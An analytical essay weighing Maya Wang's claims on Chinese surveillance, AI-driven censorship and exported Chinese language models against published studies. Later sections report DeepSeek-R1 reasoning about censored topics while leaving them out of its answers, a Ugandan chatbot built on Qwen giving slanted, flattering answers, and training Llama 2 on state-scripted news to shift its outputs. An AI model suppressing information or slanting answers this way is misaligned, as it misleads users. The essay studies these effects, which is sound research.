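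The stories are believable, partly because the health code depended heavily on cooperation. If a system asks people to enter their own travel history and scan a code at the door, some will lie or not scan. The stories are therefore poor evidence about face recognition and phone tracking, which need no cooperation.

Her claim about the press is too broad. Chinese media covered the red codes in Henan at length. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Global Times, warned that such abuse would cost the system public support, and a commentary in the Party's People's Daily called for severe punishment. But these stories were about people the code had wrongly stopped. Such people have reason to complain, while those it misses keep quiet, and probably would in a free country too. So false alarms are likely to be much better documented than misses, and censorship is only part of the reason.

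When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected on the social media site Weibo to Beijing's plan to link health codes with public transport, her comments disappeared in less than a day, Zhong reports. In *Navigating Through The Fog* (Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues, 2025), six scholars describe how hard it is for researchers to get good information on Chinese surveillance.

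It is less clear whether the government knows as little. The Xinjiang official who filled in IJOP forms by asking leading questions is an example of how bad information reaches superiors. But the government can check on its own staff without newspapers. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on the grid workers who keep watch over Chinese neighbourhoods. These workers now have to carry phones that track their movements, and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Since the government bought this system, it evidently knows that its staff cut corners, though it may not know how much they miss.

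### Measuring the effect on protest

Researchers can use purchase records in place of the missing news reports. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and makers of face-recognition AI among nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 recorded in GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world.

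A direct comparison would have misled them, because the police buy more face recognition after unrest, so the places with the most of it also tend to be the most restless. They used the weather instead. Conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether unrest breaks out in a particular place on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers asked whether weather that usually goes with more unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more face recognition. In simplified form, their model is:

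unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + controls

Here "AI" is the stock of face-recognition contracts local police had accumulated by the previous quarter, and every variable is in standard deviations, a measure of how much it usually varies. The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools. That last result makes it less likely that the smaller effect was simply due to places being richer or better run.

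The estimate is imprecise. With all the controls included, the 95 per cent confidence interval for c implies a reduction of between about 2 per cent and a little over half. Nobody controls the weather, but the police chose how much AI to buy, so something else about the places that bought more could explain the reduction.

News reports are also an unreliable source in a censored country. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This helps, but if police forces with face recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, part of the measured fall in unrest would be a fall in reporting. Wang's point about missing information therefore applies to these measurements too. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main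 reason for China's political stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the same conclusion with newer and different data. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compares the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras did reduce protests within about 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a block or two away. These results are another reason not to put much weight on how many cameras China has.

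Surveillance still relies heavily on people. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that cameras and human watchers both reduced protests, but only adding more watchers made a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. Many neighbourhoods score these grid workers out of ten each month and deduct up to five points if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Han Zhang's team, using 51,611 procurement contracts, found that protests fell in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally.

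These findings are mostly compatible with Wang's doubt. She is asking how often people evade the system, while the studies estimate whether there is less protest where the police have more surveillance technology. Surveillance can miss many people and still frighten others into staying at home. The findings do count against a stronger version of her view, that the technology is mostly for show, and they suggest that outsiders can learn more about how well surveillance works than she allows.

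*Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) comes closest to what her relatives told her. Chen and Zhan used two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. People complied more when the surveillance was new, but the effect wore off as they got used to it and revised their idea of the risk. Stepping up the surveillance could not sustain the initial gain.

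## AI in censorship and in the models China exports

People in China also find ways round the controls online, and Wang thinks AI is closing many of them.

### From banned words to hidden meanings

Wang told Feinberg and colleagues that platforms used to look mainly for forbidden words. People who could not write "June 4th", the date of the Tiananmen massacre, wrote "May 35th" instead, continuing the count of days past May 31st. They called Xi Jinping "emperor", or wrote a message on paper and posted a photograph of it. AI can work out that a phrase stands for something else and can read the writing in a photograph.

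AI should help censors most with references nobody has used before, or those whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. "May 35th" is not an ideal example, because a censor who has heard of it can add it to a list of banned terms.

Besides the White Paper protesters' blank sheets, Wang gives the word "him" as an example of evasion that still works. Platforms have banned so many nicknames for Xi that readers now tend to assume an unexplained "him" means Xi. No platform can ban the word "him", so a filter that relies on a list of banned words would miss these posts. A language model that reads the whole post might tell a complaint about Xi from one about a boyfriend, but on a big platform even a low error rate would mean deleting many harmless posts.

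In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes that China automated censorship because its internet users, 1.05 billion by 2023, were far too many for human reviewers to check. Software now scans text, pictures and video as people post them, and reviewers decide the ambiguous cases.

Law opens with a military parade in September 2025, where a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. This shows that the censors reach private messages, but it is poor evidence of what AI adds, because a newly banned keyword would have had the same effect.

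Law is more hopeful than Wang. He thinks AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read", because censorship leaves it with too little forbidden speech to learn from. He advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly so that the censors learn fewer coded phrases.

That may underrate large language models, which have often been trained on the forbidden material. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on 646 topics censored in China. For 72 of them, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. A model that can leave these subjects out of its own answers could probably recognise them in other people's posts, though a new joke might still get past it.

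Nobody has shown that AI makes censorship cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" (roughly, public security) in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He thinks the continuing need for human reviewers will keep costs high.

### WeChat outside China

In her 2021 testimony for Human Rights Watch, *Prepared Testimony to Congressional-Executive Commission on China*, Wang described how Chinese controls reach people abroad. WeChat then had an estimated 100 to 200 million users outside China, including about 19 million daily users in the United States. The company can see whom these users talk to and pay. Chinese law requires internet companies to keep logs and related data for at least six months to assist the police, and WeChat states in its privacy policy that it may have to disclose user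 information when the government asks.

Wang said that the Chinese government can know who meets whom, when and where "if it wants", but her testimony did not include a case of officials using WeChat data against somebody abroad. She also said that nobody knew whether the government was running covert influence campaigns on WeChat, because the app is difficult to research.

Wang documented censorship on WeChat. In September 2017 Jenny Kwan, a member of the Canadian parliament, posted a statement there praising the young protesters of Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement, and it soon disappeared. Kwan told Wang by email that 100 people had viewed it before "WeChat management" deleted it, and that her team had not noticed the deletion until Wang asked.

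Wang told Congress that the Chinese government had kept an elected politician from being heard by her own constituents. The email shows only that WeChat removed the post, and the testimony does not show that an official ordered it. Either way, her constituents lost access to the statement, and Chinese companies know what the government expects them to remove. But this is one post, and Wang was describing a risk when she asked Congress to imagine the same thing on a larger scale.

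The risk matters because many emigrants get their news on WeChat. In a survey of Mandarin speakers in Australia, 60 per cent called it their main source of news and information, while 23 per cent regularly used the mainstream Australian media.

### What the 2023 rules require

China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. According to Wang, developers have to keep politically sensitive data out of training and filter what the model produces.

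Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe how the government enforces this. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering a service to the public, and 238 services completed the filing in 2024. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters. This supports Wang's claims about both training data and filters, although DeepSeek's reasoning suggests much sensitive material still gets into training.

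Pan and Xu also put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

Accuracy differed less consistently between Chinese and American models. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that could be scored, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

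Deliberate compliance with the rules is by far the most likely explanation for the Chinese models' refusals, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused them. If the models were simply worse, they should also have refused more of the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap there was much smaller. If the cause were Chinese-language training data, asking in English should have removed most of the difference, but it had only a modest effect. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins could also explain that.

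The percentages don't mean much for today's models, since the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025. They also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. Qiu and colleagues found outright refusals on only 1.9 per cent of their topics, but they counted only error messages and blank replies, whereas Pan and Xu included short apologies. The two teams also asked different questions.

### A Chinese model in Uganda

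Wang's larger claim is that the models China exports carry these controls abroad. The most successful of these exports are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. A downloaded model lacks the filters on the company's app and website but retains any censorship trained into it. Wang argues that this censorship can survive fine-tuning, the further training that a local developer does to adapt a model.

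One of her examples is Sunflower, a chatbot that the Ugandan government and the non-profit Sunbird AI launched in October 2025. They built it on Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to serve some of Uganda's more than 40 languages. The China Media Project, a research group based in the United States, questioned it in Luganda, asking each question three times to allow for variation in its answers.

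Sunflower's answers on Taiwan's history and international politics were balanced, but its answers on other subjects were close to Beijing's position. It called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi is a dictator. When asked three times whether Chinese firms make it hard for Ugandan businesses to compete, it twice listed only benefits, such as jobs and know-how. The third time, it added that competition had forced local entrepreneurs to work harder.

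Sunflower's answers were also soft on Uganda's own government. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world, and many Ugandans are angry about it. Sunflower's answer attributed the salaries to the members' hard work and the need to attract talent.

Wang cites this as part of the same problem, but it doesn't fit her explanation. Alibaba's Qwen models readily mention that the salaries are controversial, so the flattering answer must have come from a later step, such as the fine-tuning, or from the model's handling of Luganda. The China Media Project concludes instead that cheap, adaptable models could give governments more control over what people read in languages the big companies neglect. The study is small and didn't include a Luganda chatbot built on an American model. It shows that a slant towards Beijing can remain after a model is adapted,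 but not how often this happens.

### Why people use the models anyway

Many users know about the censorship and don't care. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes people on Reddit who were tired of hearing about Tiananmen and wanted a good product for less money. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, pointed out that a business is more likely to need a chatbot to answer "Where is my order?" than to discuss Taiwan.

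Adoption of Chinese models is hard to measure. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that in the first half of 2025, developers used Qwen as the base for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The financial firm Ramp estimated that only 0.1 per cent of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Both figures can be true because a company that downloads a free model has no subscription.

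Wang argues that censorship should concern even users who are indifferent to it, because it distorts the data a model learns from. False information can then leak into non-political subjects, which she says "inevitably" makes the model less reliable. She has little evidence for this. Qiu and colleagues detected no censorship on technology or the environment, and the gap that Pan and Xu measured shrank on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu do mention a single case in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao. Chinese models have also scored well on general tests, which suggests that censorship has not seriously damaged their overall quality.

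Wang's argument is stronger against the claim that developers can simply remove the bias. She cites an earlier China Media Project study in which some companies tried and failed, and others did not try. A capable company can at least attempt it. Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, the American company Perplexity released a version that it said was free of political censorship. But customers cannot easily tell whether the company that built a product removed the bias, tried and failed, or never tried.

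The Chinese government presents its AI policy as fair to poorer countries. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty, and a 13-point action plan from 2025 promises developing countries support for AI that suits their conditions. A joint statement that year by China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

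Wang objects that the action plan mentions privacy but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. She also thinks China's behaviour contradicts its language about inclusion, since it uses algorithms to police minorities at home and declined to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024. These are fair criticisms of the government's sincerity, but they don't answer the argument about access to AI. Sunbird's chief executive said big technology companies would not cover Uganda's languages because it would not be profitable. A Ugandan may reasonably prefer a slanted chatbot in Luganda to none at all, and Wang does not say who should pay for a better one.

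### Are American models different?

Wang told ChinaFile that defenders of Chinese models draw a "false equivalence" when they reply, as they often do, that American companies restrict theirs too. American restrictions are usually about safety, and the public can at least in principle argue about them, whereas the Chinese state imposes its own and allows no appeal. She made the same distinction to Feinberg and colleagues, but also faulted companies in both countries over the data they collect. She said the American government is not telling ChatGPT to leave out criticism of the president, though she added that "maybe Trump wants that".

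Two studies published after that interview complicate this picture. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). From an address in Australia, it asked them for protest flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech, including China, and 14 per cent of those about freer countries.

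Osmonbekov reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five flyers against Xi but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, so such refusals are avoidable. The board used few prompts and could not determine the cause.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, identified one way Chinese controls can affect foreign models. In the Chinese part of a large public training set, they found more than 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the total, that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 of the scripted articles. After this training, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the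 Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.

Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same questions in Chinese and in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 84 per cent of the time. The researchers recognise that Chinese-language writing might lean that way even without state media, but their experiment with Llama makes state media a plausible part of the cause.

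Wang's statement to Feinberg and colleagues that political censorship is embedded in Chinese AI in a way that it isn't in American AI now looks too simple. She is still right that only the Chinese companies are under orders, and the refusal rates that Pan and Xu measured were far apart. The newer findings also suggest that Chinese information controls reach even people who never use a Chinese model, which strengthens her case.

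### The quiet debate inside China

In May 2026 President Trump visited China, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on "guardrails" for AI. The following month Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warned American negotiators not to mistake the lack of visible opposition in China for consent. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 35 per cent of Americans.

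Wang argues that private worries become public pressure only through organisations, and that Xi's government has crushed the independent ones. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions and parents suing chatbot companies all push for limits. Chinese internet users can complain about scams and lost jobs, and many people discussed a court ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker because AI had taken his job. Criticising surveillance is much more dangerous. Lao Dongyan, the law professor who criticised Beijing's health code plan, also objected to face recognition in the city's subway and later to a national online identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. In 2023, police in Shanghai questioned a man who had gone to a Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera.

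Company founders are cautious too. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dropped out of public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the government stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, which it eventually blocked. Wang concludes that Beijing's negotiators speak for the state, not everyone in China, and that they use "AI safety" partly to mean the safety of the regime.

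The Human Rights Foundation (2026) endorsed the article on 2 July but added no evidence of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* offers a different view. Its writers see growing anxiety about AI in Chinese search data and think censorship only partly explains why Chinese society has responded differently.

Wang explains convincingly why China has no organised movement against AI. She does not show that censorship is why so many Chinese people tell pollsters they like AI, and she herself says that many Chinese users are pragmatic. Comparing China with fast-growing democracies in the same survey would help separate the two explanations, but she compares it only with the United States.

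### What she asks of governments and companies

In her 2024 Senate testimony, Wang proposed using the Global Magnitsky Act, an American human rights law, to sanction Chinese companies that help with repression, and the Entity List to restrict exports to them. She also asked Congress to hold hearings on WeChat and advised politicians who use the app to register with a foreign phone number and post the same messages elsewhere.

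Her 2021 proposals would require every technology company, wherever it is based, to collect as little data as possible and assess its effect on human rights. She also suggested requiring social media platforms to disclose what they remove, including at the request of governments. Such a rule might have exposed the deletion of Kwan's post without a researcher having to ask. She wanted the government to fund open-source anti-censorship tools, as well as training for Chinese-language journalists so that emigrants would have another source of news.

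These proposals suit apps better than exported models. Sanctions cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a law about social media does not apply to a chatbot in Kampala. Wang's March 2026 article describes this problem at length but does not propose a remedy.

She also wants the American government to stop treating Chinese scientists as suspects. In *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?*, Wang (2025) accepts that Chinese espionage is real and that Beijing can pressure researchers through their families, but she criticizes Washington's response. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was supposed to catch economic spies but came to prosecute scientists of Chinese origin for minor failures to disclose grants. It won some convictions, but several important cases collapsed. Feng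 Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had to borrow hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and church members to pay his lawyers.

Wang argues that this damages security as well as people's rights, because scientists who trust the authorities are more likely to report an approach from a Chinese agent. Freedom House found some support for her view, reporting that the FBI's role in the China Initiative had made Chinese students warier of going to American law enforcement when Beijing harassed them.
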